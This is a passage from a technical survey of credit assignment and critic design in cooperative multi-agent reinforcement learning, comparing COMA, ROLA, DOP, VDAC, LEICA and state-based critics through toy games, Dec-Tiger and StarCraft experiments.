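When agents observe different things, this average removes less noise than a critic that sees only the agent's own history. Suppose $x$ contains both bits in the Guess Game, where each agent guesses a bit that only the other can see. Averaging over agent 2's guesses still leaves agent 1 with an advantage of +5 for a right guess and −5 for a wrong one, so agent 1's update is as noisy as with COMA.

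The exact average also takes a lot of computation, because it needs the joint critic's value for all $|U|^n$ joint actions at every step. Ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions. A program can instead draw $M$ combinations of teammates' actions from their policies and average over those. In the Morning Game with uniform policies, this cuts the variance of agent 1's update from 0.25 to $0.25/M$ without adding bias, if the joint critic is exact. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the same kind of averaging outside cooperative teams, using a centralised critic to average over the actions that a player does not control.

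### How ROLA trains its critics

Xiao and colleagues prefer to learn the average. Their method, ROLA (short for Robust Local Advantage), trains one joint critic for the team and one local critic per agent. After every two episodes, it goes through these steps:

1. The program trains the joint critic towards $r + \gamma Q(x', \mathbf{a}')$, where older copies of the agents' policies supply the next joint action $\mathbf{a}'$.
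2. It trains each local critic towards $r + \gamma Q_i^{\text{loc}}(x', a_i')$. To get $a_i'$, it draws a whole joint action with probability proportional to $\exp Q(x', \mathbf{a}')$, a softmax over the joint critic's values, and keeps only agent $i$'s part.
3. It computes each agent's local advantage, $Q_i^{\text{loc}}(x, a_i) - \sum_b \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q_i^{\text{loc}}(x, b)$.
4. It multiplies this advantage by the agent's score, updates the actor and discards the episodes.

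The joint critic therefore never enters the actor's update directly. It only picks the next action in the local critic's target.

An exact draw from the softmax requires the value of every joint action at the next step, so the method as written has the same exponential growth in computation as the exact average. Xiao and colleagues nonetheless describe it as much more practical than the exact average, saying it avoids this growth. An approximate draw could avoid it, for instance by changing one agent's action at a time.

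### The future that the local critic values

An ordinary local critic takes the next action from the agent's own policy, so it learns the value of what the team is currently doing. ROLA's softmax changes that. Let $\sigma_i(b \mid x')$ be the probability that the joint draw gives agent $i$ the action $b$. After enough training under fixed policies, the local critic satisfies

$$Q_i^{\text{loc}}(x, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\Big[\, r + \gamma \sum_{b} \sigma_i(b \mid x')\, Q_i^{\text{loc}}(x', b) \Big].$$

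The correct equation has $\pi_i$ where this one has $\sigma_i$. The teammates' actions still come from their actual policies, because the rewards and next states come from recorded episodes. So the critic estimates the return if agent $i$ switched to the softmax from the next step on while its teammates carried on as before, which is not how the team behaves.

In a one-step game there is no next action, so the target is the reward and the critic is exact. In longer games the error is $\gamma$ times the expected difference between the next state's value when agent $i$ follows $\sigma_i$ and its value when the agent follows $\pi_i$. This error cancels in the local advantage if it is the same for all the agent's current actions, but it biases the gradient when the agent's action affects which state comes next.

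Suppose agent 1 first decides whether the team stays home, where it plays the Morning Game, or goes to a café, where it earns a fixed 1.2. There is no discounting, and every choice is made uniformly at random. The true value of staying home is 1. A softmax over the joint values 3, 0, 0 and 1 gives cereal a probability of 0.85, and agent 1's local critic has the correct values, 1.5 for cereal and 0.5 for pickles. ROLA's target for staying home is therefore $0.85 \times 1.5 + 0.15 \times 0.5 = 1.35$. The true gradient for the logit of staying home is $0.25 \times (1 - 1.2) = -0.05$, but ROLA's is about +0.04.

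The error helps here, because the team will soon learn to earn 3 at home. Xiao and colleagues make a similar argument for the softmax. They expect it to give each local critic a central controller's information about good joint actions, which should steer the actors away from poor local optima. They also count the drawn actions as extra training data, and they expect that using two critics will counteract overestimation.

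The equations support this only in part. The drawn actions never take place, so they bring in no new rewards. An ordinary local critic uses the agent's own next action rather than picking actions for their high estimates, so it has little of this overestimation to correct. As for coordination, the target contains only one agent's half of the good joint action. In the Climb Game, the best pair of actions gives a reward of 11, but a mismatch can give −30. If both agents choose uniformly, the average reward is −3.4. The softmax draws the first action, agent 1's half of the best pair, 97% of the time, but the partner chooses its half only a third of the time, and agent 1's critic values the first action at −6.3. ROLA's target for entering the game is then also about −6.3, so the softmax undervalues a game that needs coordination. In the Climb Game by itself, which lasts one step, ROLA has the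 same expected gradient as independent actor-critic.

Some of the error also remains after training. The barista who cannot see whether a customer wants coffee or tea earns 0 on average under any policy. But if $x$ is the true state, as in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues, the softmax picks the right drink 88% of the time. ROLA then values opening the shop at 0.76, so the barista would turn down a sure reward of 0.5 to open it.

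The scale of the rewards also matters, because the softmax has no temperature to adjust for it. When the agents in the Morning Game choose cereal and milk with 95% probability each, the expected payoff is 2.71 and ROLA's target is 2.43. If every payoff is a tenth as large, the softmax is close to uniform, and the target is 0.15 when the expected payoff is 0.27. In most tasks, the experiments reduced such errors by using three or five actual rewards before the critic's estimate.

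### Experiments with ROLA

Xiao and colleagues tested ROLA on four tasks, each in two levels of difficulty, with 20 training runs per method:

| Task | Agents | Joint actions | Reward | Result for ROLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture Target | 2 | 25 | 1 when both agents reach a moving target together | highest return |
| Box Pushing | 2 | 16 | 100 when either agent gets a box to the goal | fastest to reach the optimum |
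| Cooperative Navigation | 3 | 729 | at every step, a penalty for landmarks far from any agent | fastest, highest return |
| Antipodal Navigation | 4 | 625 | each agent's own penalty for distance from its landmark | slightly faster than the next best |

Capture Target is the noisiest of these. Agents do not see each other, they see the target only 70% of the time, and 10% of their moves take them to the wrong place. Runs with ROLA varied much less there than runs with independent actor-critic or with a joint critic that estimates the state's value.

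The other comparison methods included one with attention-based critics, one that learns a private reward for each agent, one that averages an agent's contribution over sampled groups of teammates, and COMA. COMA learned Box Pushing more slowly than the joint state-value critic. On the same task, independent actor-critic did better than the joint-critic methods other than ROLA. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the task, because each agent only needs to push the nearest box.

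These results show that ROLA works well on small teams, but they don't show that the softmax is the reason. The comparisons don't include a version of ROLA that draws the next action from the agent's own policy, which would isolate the softmax's effect. ROLA also updated its local critics four times per round in three of the tasks, while independent actor-critic updated its critics once. Xiao and colleagues chose each method's settings by an extensive search, which makes the comparison fairer, but the extra updates remain a possible explanation for ROLA's results.

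The exact expected counterfactual advantage did much worse than ROLA in all four tasks, in both final return and speed. This is surprising, because with an exact joint critic it would have no bias and no noise from the teammates' choices. Xiao and colleagues mainly blame the critic, because the average includes joint actions on which it has had too little training, and a single network's errors directly affect the actor's update. They add that the method lacks ROLA's centralised sampling. The first explanation is plausible, since averaging does not remove errors that many estimates share. It would also be a reason to train local critics directly on recorded rewards, with or without a softmax.

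### Splitting the joint value into one part per agent

A joint critic can also have a form that makes the average trivial. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *DOP*, build it as a weighted sum of individual critics:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i} k_i(\mathbf{h})\, Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i) + b(\mathbf{h}), \qquad k_i(\mathbf{h}) \ge 0.$$

The program trains the whole sum on the team's reward, and the individual critics emerge from that training without any reward of their own. When one computes COMA's advantage from such a critic, the teammates' terms are the same in the value and in the baseline, so they cancel:

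$$A_i = k_i(\mathbf{h}) \Big[ Q_i(\mathbf{h}, a_i) - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, Q_i(\mathbf{h}, b) \Big].$$

The result no longer depends on the teammates' actions. DOP leaves out the subtracted average and multiplies the score by $k_i Q_i$, which gives the same expected gradient. Averaging the joint value over all agents' actions takes only $n|U|$ terms. On a StarCraft map with ten agents and 20 actions each, that is 200 terms instead of about ten trillion.

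The drawback is that a sum cannot represent interactions. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived what a plain sum of individual values learns instead. For a state $s$ that all agents observe and training targets $y$, the least-squares solution is

$$Q_i(s, a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}}\big[y(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] - \frac{n-1}{n}\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{a}}\big[y(s, \mathbf{a})\big] + w_i(s),$$

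where the $w_i$ are arbitrary numbers that add up to zero. The averages run over the actions in the training data, and the agents must have chosen those actions independently. In the Morning Game with uniform data, and with both $w_i$ at zero, cereal gets $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ and pickles get $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$. Milk and vodka likewise get 1 and 0.

| Breakfast | Payoff | Additive critic |
|---|---|---|
| cereal, milk | 3 | 2 |
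| cereal, vodka | 0 | 1 |
| pickles, milk | 0 | 1 |
| pickles, vodka | 1 | 0 |

Every entry is off by 1, but agent 1's gradient is correct. The fit correctly values cereal 1 higher than pickles, and the average update is 0.25. The fit omits only the interaction, which contributes nothing to the expected gradient. When the data come from the current policies, the error also doesn't spread to earlier steps, because the interaction averages to zero in the expected value of the next state.

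Wang, Han and colleagues prove only that each individual critic ranks its agent's actions correctly. For an additive critic with positive weights, their argument also shows that the differences in value between actions are exact, which is a stronger result. The argument assumes a critic that stores a separate value for every action and fits fixed true values, weighted by the current policies. Neural networks trained on their own estimates only approximate these conditions.

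An additive critic can give the right expected gradient even when some of its values are badly wrong, as the game used to test DOP shows. Three agents have 14 actions each, and the team earns 10 for one particular combination and −10 for all others. With uniform policies, the best additive critic values the winning combination at −9.7 instead of 10, but it still gives each agent the right expected gradient. In the experiment, DOP's values had larger errors than COMA's, but its gradients were much less noisy and its results were better.

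#### Old data brings the bias back

The interaction drops out only if the data reflect what teammates do now. Suppose agent 2 currently pours milk half the time, but the critic learns from older episodes in which it poured milk 20% of the time. Cereal then averages 0.6 and pickles 0.8, so agent 1's gradient is −0.05 instead of 0.25. A joint critic that stores all four payoffs would not make this mistake, since the payoffs have not changed. DOP gives old and new episodes equal weight in the critic's loss. In this example, the average milk rate would then be 35% and the gradient 0.1, which has the correct sign but is less than half the correct size.

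Pooling old episodes can also violate the condition that agents choose independently. If the team first favoured cereal with milk and later pickles with vodka, the agents' choices are correlated in the pooled data even though the agents never coordinated within an episode.

Wang, Ren and colleagues found a worse problem with Q-learning, whose targets assume the best next action. In a game with two states, additive values trained on uniformly random actions grew without limit when the discount factor was above 0.8. They also proved that, with data from nearly greedy policies, at least one stable set of values exists and leads to the optimal policy. DOP's critic averages over the current policies instead of taking the best next action, so the result doesn't describe DOP, but it is a reason for caution about old data.

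Wang, Han and colleagues found that DOP did much better in StarCraft with old episodes than without them. They also tried a version that estimates the average next value from 200 sampled joint actions. With larger teams, it did worse than even the version trained only on new episodes, which makes sampling a less promising replacement for the exact average.

The version without old data differs from COMA only in its additive critic. On one map, COMA's policies deteriorated after two million steps while this version kept learning steadily, which is good evidence that the critic itself helps. Wang, Han and colleagues attribute this to a "centralized-decentralized mismatch", in which one agent's poor choices make its teammates' good actions look bad. An additive critic removes the noise around the average over the teammates' choices, but it keeps the average itself, which is part of that problem.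 In the Climb Game, its agents would still move towards the safe third action.

#### Splitting the value of the state

Su, Adams and Beling (2020), in *Value-Decomposition Multi-Agent Actor-Critics*, split the value of the state instead of the value of the actions. In VDAC-sum, the team's value is the sum of local values, $V(s) = \sum_i V_i(o_i)$, each computed from one agent's observation. In VDAC-mix, a network combines the local values in such a way that raising any of them never lowers the total. All actors multiply their scores by the same temporal-difference error:

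$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

The split therefore affects how the critic learns, but it does not give each agent a separate credit signal. In the Morning Game, every agent's multiplier is the payoff minus 1, as it is with any state-value baseline.

A poor fit is harmless in $V(s)$, which is a baseline, but it can do harm in $V(s')$, because the agents' actions help determine the next state. Suppose the team earns 1 one step later if its two agents stand at different landmarks, and each local value depends only on that agent's position. If the four arrangements are equally common, the best-fitting sum of local values is 0.5 for every arrangement. Now suppose agent 1 knows in advance which landmark agent 2 is heading for. Going to the other landmark always earns the team 1, but the target is the same for both moves, so agent 1's expected gradient is zero. Using several actual rewards in the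 target, as Su and colleagues do, would include the missing payoff.

Xiao and colleagues argue that constraints in both versions of VDAC, and in DOP, keep the critic from learning the true joint value. In their experiments ROLA outperformed all three, and VDAC-sum did worst. The objection is weaker for VDAC-mix, because its mixing network adds a final term that can be any function of the state. In principle it can therefore represent any state value, whatever the local values are. Their other explanation, that the extra network takes longer to train, may better account for its slower learning.

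### A predictor without teammates' actions

A network other than a critic can average over teammates' actions. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) trains teams to face opponents whose strategies vary between episodes. For each agent, the paper's method, LEICA, learns to predict the parts of the next state that the team can change directly, such as its own units' positions and the enemy's health. The predictor receives the state, a summary of the agent's history and the agent's own action, but not the teammates' actions. Because it is trained on current episodes with squared error, it learns the average outcome over those missing actions.

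LEICA then compares the predicted change after the chosen action with the average over the agent's policy:

$$\Delta_i = \big|\hat S_i(a_i) - S\big| - \sum_{b} \pi_i(b \mid h_i)\, \big|\hat S_i(b) - S\big|.$$

This has the form of a local advantage but uses predicted changes instead of values. A weighted sum of its components is added to the team's reward as a small bonus. Early in training, the weights favour changes that influence how the opponent responds, and later they favour changes that the critic's value is most sensitive to.

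Unlike a baseline, a bonus changes the agents' objective, so an agent may give up some team reward to cause larger changes in the state. The subtraction limits this because only the immediate bonus affects the expected gradient, as with the difference rewards in Dr.Reinforce. Without the subtraction, the bonus is never negative and adds up over the episode, which rewards the agent for continually changing the state.

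Kim and colleagues tested the parts of the method in SMAX, a fast simulator of StarCraft-like battles. The teams trained against ten opponent configurations and then also faced five new ones, with eight runs on each of five maps:

| Version | Win rate, familiar opponents | Win rate, new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| LEICA with a hand-made division of the state | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| Without the bonus | 59.4% | 28.1% |
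| With the bonus but without the subtraction | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Multi-agent PPO alone | 53.7% | 19.7% |

The bonus without its counterfactual average was worse than no bonus, so the subtraction does more here than reduce noise.

Leaving out the teammates' actions can also hide an agent's influence, because the predictor averages the next state over those actions before LEICA measures how far the state has moved. If agent 1 pushes a box and agent 2's action decides whether it slides left or right, the average predicted movement can be zero, and agent 1 then gets no bonus even though its push always moves the box.

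## Bias that enters through the critic

An error in the baseline doesn't change an agent's expected gradient, but an error in the value of the action the agent took can. Larger batches reduce noise but not this bias, because the critic's error is the same in every sample.

### How a critic's errors reach the gradient

Write the learned critic as the true value plus an error, $\hat Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) + e(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$. At a single time step, agent $i$'s expected update is then the true gradient plus

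$$\text{bias}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, e(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \mathbf{s}_i \,\big],$$

where $\mathbf{s}_i$ is the agent's score. Subtracting the counterfactual baseline doesn't alter this, even when the program computes the baseline from the same faulty critic.

For a fixed history and fixed teammates' actions, the bias is $\sum_{a_i} e(\mathbf{h}, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\, \nabla \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. If the error is the same for every action the agent could have taken, it cancels, just as a baseline does. An error that varies with the agent's action usually remains. It can still cancel over many updates, because the score depends only on what the agent knows and does, so only the average error for each of its histories and actions matters:

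$$\text{bias}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \bar e_i(h_i, a_i)\, \mathbf{s}_i \,\big], \qquad \bar e_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[e(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big].$$

Suppose that a joint critic in the Morning Game values cereal with milk at 2 instead of 3, and that both policies are uniform. This breakfast has a probability of 0.25 and agent 1's score for it is 0.5, so the bias is $0.25 \times (-1) \times 0.5 = -0.125$. The expected gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.125. At a value of 1 it would be zero, and below 1 agent 1 would learn to prefer pickles. Other errors affect the two agents differently:

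| Error in the joint critic | Agent 1's gradient | Agent 2's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| cereal with milk 1 too low | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| all four breakfasts 1 too low | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| both breakfasts with milk 1 too low | 0.25 | 0 |
| cereal with milk 1 too low, cereal with vodka 1 too high | 0.25 | 0 |

When the critic undervalues both breakfasts with milk, agent 1 still learns normally because the error is the same for both foods. But agent 2's gradient no longer favors pouring milk. In the last row, the error varies with agent 1's food but averages to zero over the drinks.

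### Using the sampled return instead

A program can remove this bias by using the team's actual return and keeping the critic only for the baseline. With the same faulty critic, agent 1's baseline is 1 with milk instead of 1.5. The four breakfasts give updates of 1, 0.5, −0.25 and −0.25, which average 0.25 again.

Updates from sampled payoffs are unbiased but noisier. In this example, their variance is 0.281, compared with 0.141 for updates that use the critic's own values. When updates are averaged over $N$ breakfasts, the expected squared error is $0.281/N$ with sampled payoffs and $0.141/N + 0.0156$ with the critic, where 0.0156 is the square of the bias. The critic therefore gives the better estimate for batches of fewer than nine breakfasts, and sampled payoffs do for batches of nine or more.

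A critic helps more in longer episodes. If ten more breakfasts follow the first and the agents keep choosing uniformly, the later payoffs add 15 to the variance of the return. This raises the variance of agent 1's first update from 0.25 to 4, even with an exact baseline. An exact critic would prevent this increase by replacing those ten payoffs with their average.

MA-POCA, the method of Cohen and colleagues, subtracts its learned counterfactual baseline from a TD($\lambda$) return, which mixes actual rewards with the critic's estimates at later steps. Errors in those estimates bias the gradient if they differ between the situations that the agent's actions lead to, but errors in the baseline do not. COMA is also exposed to errors at the current step, because it uses the critic's value for the chosen action.

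### Values that go out of date

Even an exact critic becomes wrong when the agents' policies change. Suppose agent 1's local critic has learned the right values for a partner who pours milk half the time, 1.5 for cereal and 0.5 for pickles. If agent 2 then switches to pouring milk only 10% of the time, the right values become 0.3 and 0.9, and agent 1's true gradient is −0.15, but the old values still give +0.25.

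With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the critic's remaining error on average, and each food needs ten updates after the switch before the critic on average ranks pickles above cereal. A higher rate would correct the error faster but make the values fluctuate more, since the payoffs for one food vary with the drink. With uniform policies and a rate of 0.1, the estimated gap between the foods typically differs from its true value of 1 by about 0.36. A rate of 0.01 reduces this difference to 0.11, but each food then needs 98 updates.

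A joint critic avoids the problem in this game because the payoffs of the four breakfasts stay the same. It gives agent 1 the correct average gradient of −0.15 as soon as agent 2 changes.

In games with several steps, however, a joint critic's values also include the rewards from later actions, which depend on everyone's policy. In the earlier example, agent 1 first chooses between breakfast at home and a café with a reward of 1.2. Staying home is worth 1 under uniform policies, but 1.3 if agent 2 starts pouring milk 80% of the time. A joint critic that still has the old value would then favor the café. Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that both kinds of critic can have such outdated values, and that the errors can compound because each target contains the critic's own estimate of the next step. They expected the problem to be less severe for joint critics because their targets vary less.

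Local critics give steadier updates than joint critics, but their values are more likely to be wrong, so Lyu and colleagues do not expect either kind to be better in every case. The argument is plausible for a moderate number of agents, but in a large team a joint critic has many more combinations of inputs to learn and may be inaccurate for the rare ones.

### Critics that receive the true state

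In a simulator, the critic can often receive the true state, which is usually a much shorter input than all the agents' histories. COMA and MADDPG, a method for continuous actions from the same year, made such critics popular. But a critic that receives the state without the histories can be wrong even after unlimited training, because the agents act on what they have observed rather than on the state.

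#### The tiger behind the door

Dec-Tiger, a standard test problem, has two agents and two doors, with a tiger behind one door. At each step, an agent can open a door or listen. When both listen, the team gets a reward of −2, and each agent hears a noise from the tiger's side with 85% probability and from the other side otherwise. Opening a door ends the episode. The team gets 20 if both agents open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door and −100 if they open different doors. If only one agent opens a door, the team gets 9 for the safe door and −101 for the tiger's.

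In 2024, Lyu and colleagues calculated the expected return for two agents that each listen twice and then open the door that seems safer, choosing at random if the agent heard one noise from each side. Each agent picks the safe door 85% of the time, independently of the other, so opening the doors earns −12.175 on average. Including the cost of listening, the average return for the episode is −16.175.

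A state critic has no information about how often the agents have listened. It knows only where the tiger is, and during an episode the agents listen at two of the three steps. Without discounting, its value for listening therefore satisfies

$$Q = -2 + \tfrac{2}{3}\, Q + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(-12.175),$$

which gives $Q = -18.175$. This is what the team would earn if it listened three times on average instead of twice. The value is the same wherever the tiger is, and it stays the same whatever the agents have heard:

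| What the agents have heard | True value of listening now | State critic's value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | −16.175 | −18.175 |
| each heard left once and right once | −14.175 | −18.175 |
| both heard left twice | 17.93 | −18.175 |
| agent 1 heard left twice, agent 2 heard right twice | −102 | −18.175 |

(For the third row, Lyu and colleagues give 19.93, which leaves out the cost of listening once more.)

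Listening is useful only to agents that are uncertain. At the start, opening a door agreed in advance yields −15 on average, while listening once and then opening yields −14.175, an improvement of 0.825. After both agents have heard the tiger on the left twice, another noise would not change what they do, so listening only reduces the reward by 2. A state critic cannot represent this difference. Listening leaves the tiger where it is, so the critic's value is the same before and after, and the temporal-difference error for listening is always −2. Amato (2024) points out in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that such a critic never makes information-gathering actions look worthwhile.

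#### When the gradient has the wrong sign

A simpler example is the barista who gets a reward of 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Suppose the barista can first ask what the customer wants, which reduces the reward by 0.5 but guarantees the right drink. The expected reward is then 0.5 for asking and 0 for guessing. If the barista asks half the time, the true gradient for the logit of asking is $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$.

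Asking does not change the state, which is the customer's preference. A state critic therefore assigns the same value, 0.25, whether or not the barista has asked, even though a barista who has asked will certainly earn 1. Asking then appears to be worth $-0.5 + 0.25 = -0.25$. The gradient becomes −0.0625, and the barista learns to stop asking.

Using the state in a baseline adds no bias, because the state is determined before the barista acts. If the program subtracts the state's value of 0.25 from the sampled return, the gradient is 0.125 again. The state critic causes bias only when its value replaces part of the return.

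### What Lyu and colleagues proved

The example policies in Dec-Tiger also illustrate the proof that state critics can be biased. The joint histories in the first two rows of the table both make every state equally likely, but the agents act differently after each one, and the histories' true values differ by 2. A state critic's value, averaged over the possible states, must be the same for both histories, so it is wrong for at least one. Lyu and colleagues then prove that such errors can carry over to the policy gradient.

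Defining a state's value takes some care because the agents can act differently in the same state at different steps. In Dec-Tiger, when the tiger is on the left, they listen with probability 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the third. Lyu and colleagues weight the steps by how often the team visits the state, with later visits discounted, which gives the ⅔ and ⅓ above.

They also prove that when a state critic is unbiased, its gradient has at least as much variance as that of a joint critic based on histories. With exact values, a state critic therefore never improves on the history critic in both bias and variance, although a biased state critic can have lower variance.

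Adding the histories back removes the bias. If the critic receives both the joint history and the state, its value averaged over the states that are possible given the history is the correct history value:

$$Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = \mathbb{E}_{s \mid \mathbf{h}}\big[\, Q(\mathbf{h}, s, \mathbf{a}) \,\big].$$

The agent's score does not depend on the state, so this averaging happens over many updates, just as it does for the teammates' actions. The expected gradient is correct, but the state adds noise. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) generalises the result for a single agent, showing that a critic with the history can also use any signal derived from the state, even the action that an expert with full information would choose.

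#### Reusing the policy's memory

A critic that takes both the state and the history normally needs its own recurrent network to condense the history, in addition to the policy's. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that a single learning agent does not need this second network. Their critic takes the state and the policy's memory, which is the set of numbers in which the policy's recurrent network stores the history.

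The proof works through the episode one step at a time. The memory determines the probability of each action, the state and action determine the probability of each next state, and the new state determines the probability of each next observation. The old memory, the action and the observation then produce the new memory. Once the state and the memory are known, the rest of the history does not help predict future rewards. The memory alone is not enough, because two histories can leave the same memory but make different states likely.

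The critic was tested on a simulated drone that uses a camera to chase another drone, with 20 runs per method. The drone learned faster with this critic than with one that had a separate recurrent network. This critic had a slight advantage over a state-only critic in an arena where a wall could hide the target. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) also supports giving the critic the state when the policy relies on a limited memory, though its analysis covers only linear critics.

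The same proof should work for a team if the critic receives every agent's memory. The state and one agent's memory would not be enough, because the teammates act on their own memories. Louette and colleagues leave settings with other learning agents to future work, partly because those agents' behaviour keeps changing.

### COMA's convergence claim

Foerster and colleagues based their convergence lemma on the argument that COMA follows the same gradient as a single-agent actor-critic method. According to Lyu and colleagues, that argument holds only when the agents observe the full state. Otherwise, the lemma does not guarantee convergence, and a state-based critic can push the policies in a direction that lowers the expected return, as in the barista example.

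The lemma excludes this case because it requires a compatible critic, which is a weighted sum of the components of the policies' scores. If the policies depend on histories, so do the scores, and a critic that receives only the state cannot compute them. Giving the critic the joint history, either instead of the state or alongside it, removes this obstacle, but the lemma's other conditions still apply.

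Amato calls COMA's use of a state critic incorrect. This criticism does not apply to the counterfactual baseline, which works the same way with a critic based on histories.

### Why common benchmarks hide the problem

State critics still do well in many experiments. When Lyu and colleagues trained COMA with different critics on several StarCraft maps, the state critic gave the best results on most of them. They attribute this to the fact that each agent observes itself and everything within a certain radius, without noise, and units farther away rarely affect what it should do. The agent therefore gains little from remembering earlier observations, so different histories that lead to the same state have similar values. As a result, the state critic has little bias, and it doesn't have to learn which parts of a long history to ignore.

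The problem does not show up in some other tasks, even though the agents see very little. In one, two agents must meet on a grid without seeing each other. They can go to a spot chosen during training and wait there, which takes no memory. Lyu and colleagues warn that memoryless policies do not in general make a state critic unbiased. Such policies do make it unbiased if each observation depends only on the current state, because the state and the joint action then determine the probabilities of everything that follows. The warning applies when observations also depend on the last action, as in Dec-Tiger, where an agent hears the tiger only if it listens.

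The difference appears in tasks where memory helps. In the pursuit task Predator and Prey, critics with both history and state clearly outperformed critics with only one, especially late in training. In a recycling task, agents can see their own battery levels but not their teammate's, and two agents must work together to collect a large item. The agents did not collect the large items with any of the critics, so the state critic's extra information did not help them cooperate.

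In Dec-Tiger, noise also outweighed accuracy. History-based joint critics are unbiased in theory, but agents trained with them learned to open an agreed door without listening. Agents with local critics did better. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the joint critic's noisier updates, which keep the policies changing and make it hard for both agents to open the same door after listening. The rewards support this explanation. Two agents that listen twice and each pick the safe door 85% of the time earn −16.175, which is worse than the −15 from opening an agreed door without listening, so listening helps only if the agents coordinate well.

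Their overall assessment, which Amato largely shares, is roughly this:

| Critic's inputs besides actions | Expected gradient with exact values | Noise in the updates | Ease of learning the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent's own history | correct | lowest | hard, because teammates change |
| joint history | correct | higher | steadier targets, but many inputs |
| state | can be wrong | no fixed rank | often easiest |
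| joint history and state | correct | highest | often easier than joint history alone |

For an unfamiliar task, Lyu and colleagues recommend a critic that uses both the joint history and the state. It performed about as well as the alternatives on most tasks and usually did better on the more complicated ones. Amato notes that nobody knows exactly why adding the state makes the values easier to learn. Lyu and colleagues recommend local critics when no simulator is available for central training.

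### Agents that leave an episode early

A critic also needs a value for what happens after an agent has died or run out of battery. If an agent's record ends at its death, the program treats all later rewards as zero. This error depends on the agent's own action, so it biases the gradient against any sacrifice that helps the team. Cohen and colleagues call crediting such actions "posthumous credit assignment".

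The bias appeared in a game where an agent has to die to make a dragon drop a key. Agents trained separately with PPO learned to use the key when they found one, but they succeeded only about half the time, when an agent ran into the dragon by accident. Their results then declined, apparently because they learned to avoid the dragon.

The usual remedy is an absorbing state. After an agent dies, it receives a fixed placeholder observation, often all zeros, until the episode ends for all agents, and its actions have no effect. The team's later rewards can then count towards the agent's last real action.

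However, the placeholder makes the critic's targets noisy, because the same input can precede success or failure. Suppose the team escapes 80% of the time after an agent dies killing the dragon, and 20% of the time after an agent dies without killing it. If both kinds of death are equally common, a local critic that receives only the placeholder learns a value of 0.5. One-step targets then give both deaths the same credit, although their true values differ by 0.6. A critic with the agent's complete history could tell them apart, as could a joint critic that receives the observations of the surviving teammates, who may see the key.

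The placeholder must also differ from any real observation. Cohen and colleagues trained a network to average up to ten numbers between 0.25 and 0.75, with a fixed placeholder for any missing numbers. Learning took longer when more numbers could be missing, and with a placeholder of 0.4 the network could not solve the task, because 0.4 could also be one of the actual inputs. A network with attention, which received only the numbers present, learned faster. The comparison somewhat favours attention because that network ends by averaging its outputs, which is close to the task itself.

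MA-POCA's critic likewise receives only the active agents. When an agent dies, the critic's target for that step includes the surviving team's later value, so credit reaches the dead agent without a placeholder. With absorbing states, it makes sense to exclude an agent's steps after death from the actor's update. The true counterfactual advantage at those steps is zero, but an inexact critic may still assign different values to the dead agent's meaningless actions, and the update would carry those errors into the agent's policy.

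## How the methods have performed in experiments

Foerster and colleagues found in 2017 that COMA beat every other learning method in their tests. But in most later studies it ranked near the bottom, often behind methods that give every agent the same advantage.

### COMA in StarCraft

The original tests were small StarCraft battles. Each agent controlled one unit, and the game's AI controlled an enemy team of the same make-up. An agent could see only as far as its weapon could shoot. This limit also disabled a built-in command that walks a unit into range before it fires. A simple script that runs into range and shoots one enemy at a time won 98% of five-marine battles with a full view and 66% with the limited view. The team's reward was the damage it dealt minus half the damage it took, plus 10 points for each kill. A win added 200 points plus the team's remaining health.

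Foerster and colleagues trained each method 35 times on each of four maps. Besides COMA, they tested both forms of independent actor-critic, with history values and with action values. A third method uses a central critic that values only the state, and a fourth has a joint critic but subtracts the state's value instead of the counterfactual baseline. The average win rates at the end of training, in percent, were:

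| Map | Script | Independent, history value | Independent, action value | Central state value | Joint critic minus state value | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 47 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 58 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 18 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 19 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns show the effect of the baseline, which adds 4 to 10 percentage points. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the difference is clear with wraiths, borderline with five marines and with dragoons and zealots, and within the noise with three marines. The counterfactual baseline could help because it removes the teammates' separate effect. It could also help because it comes from the same network as the value of the chosen action, so any error common to all of an agent's actions cancels, which does not happen with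 a separately learned state value. The experiment does not separate these two possible benefits.

It is harder to say how much the joint critic itself contributed. The independent critics received only what one agent could see and shared most of their network with the actor, while the joint critic received the full state and had its own network. The gap between 56% and 83% with three marines therefore reflects several differences.

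With dragoons and zealots, every learned method did worse than the script. COMA's best run won 65% of its games, while the best published controller, which saw the whole map and commanded every unit, had won 90%. The gap was smaller with five marines (95% against 100%). Foerster and colleagues had tuned the settings only coarsely, and only on the five-marine map.

### Joint critics against local critics

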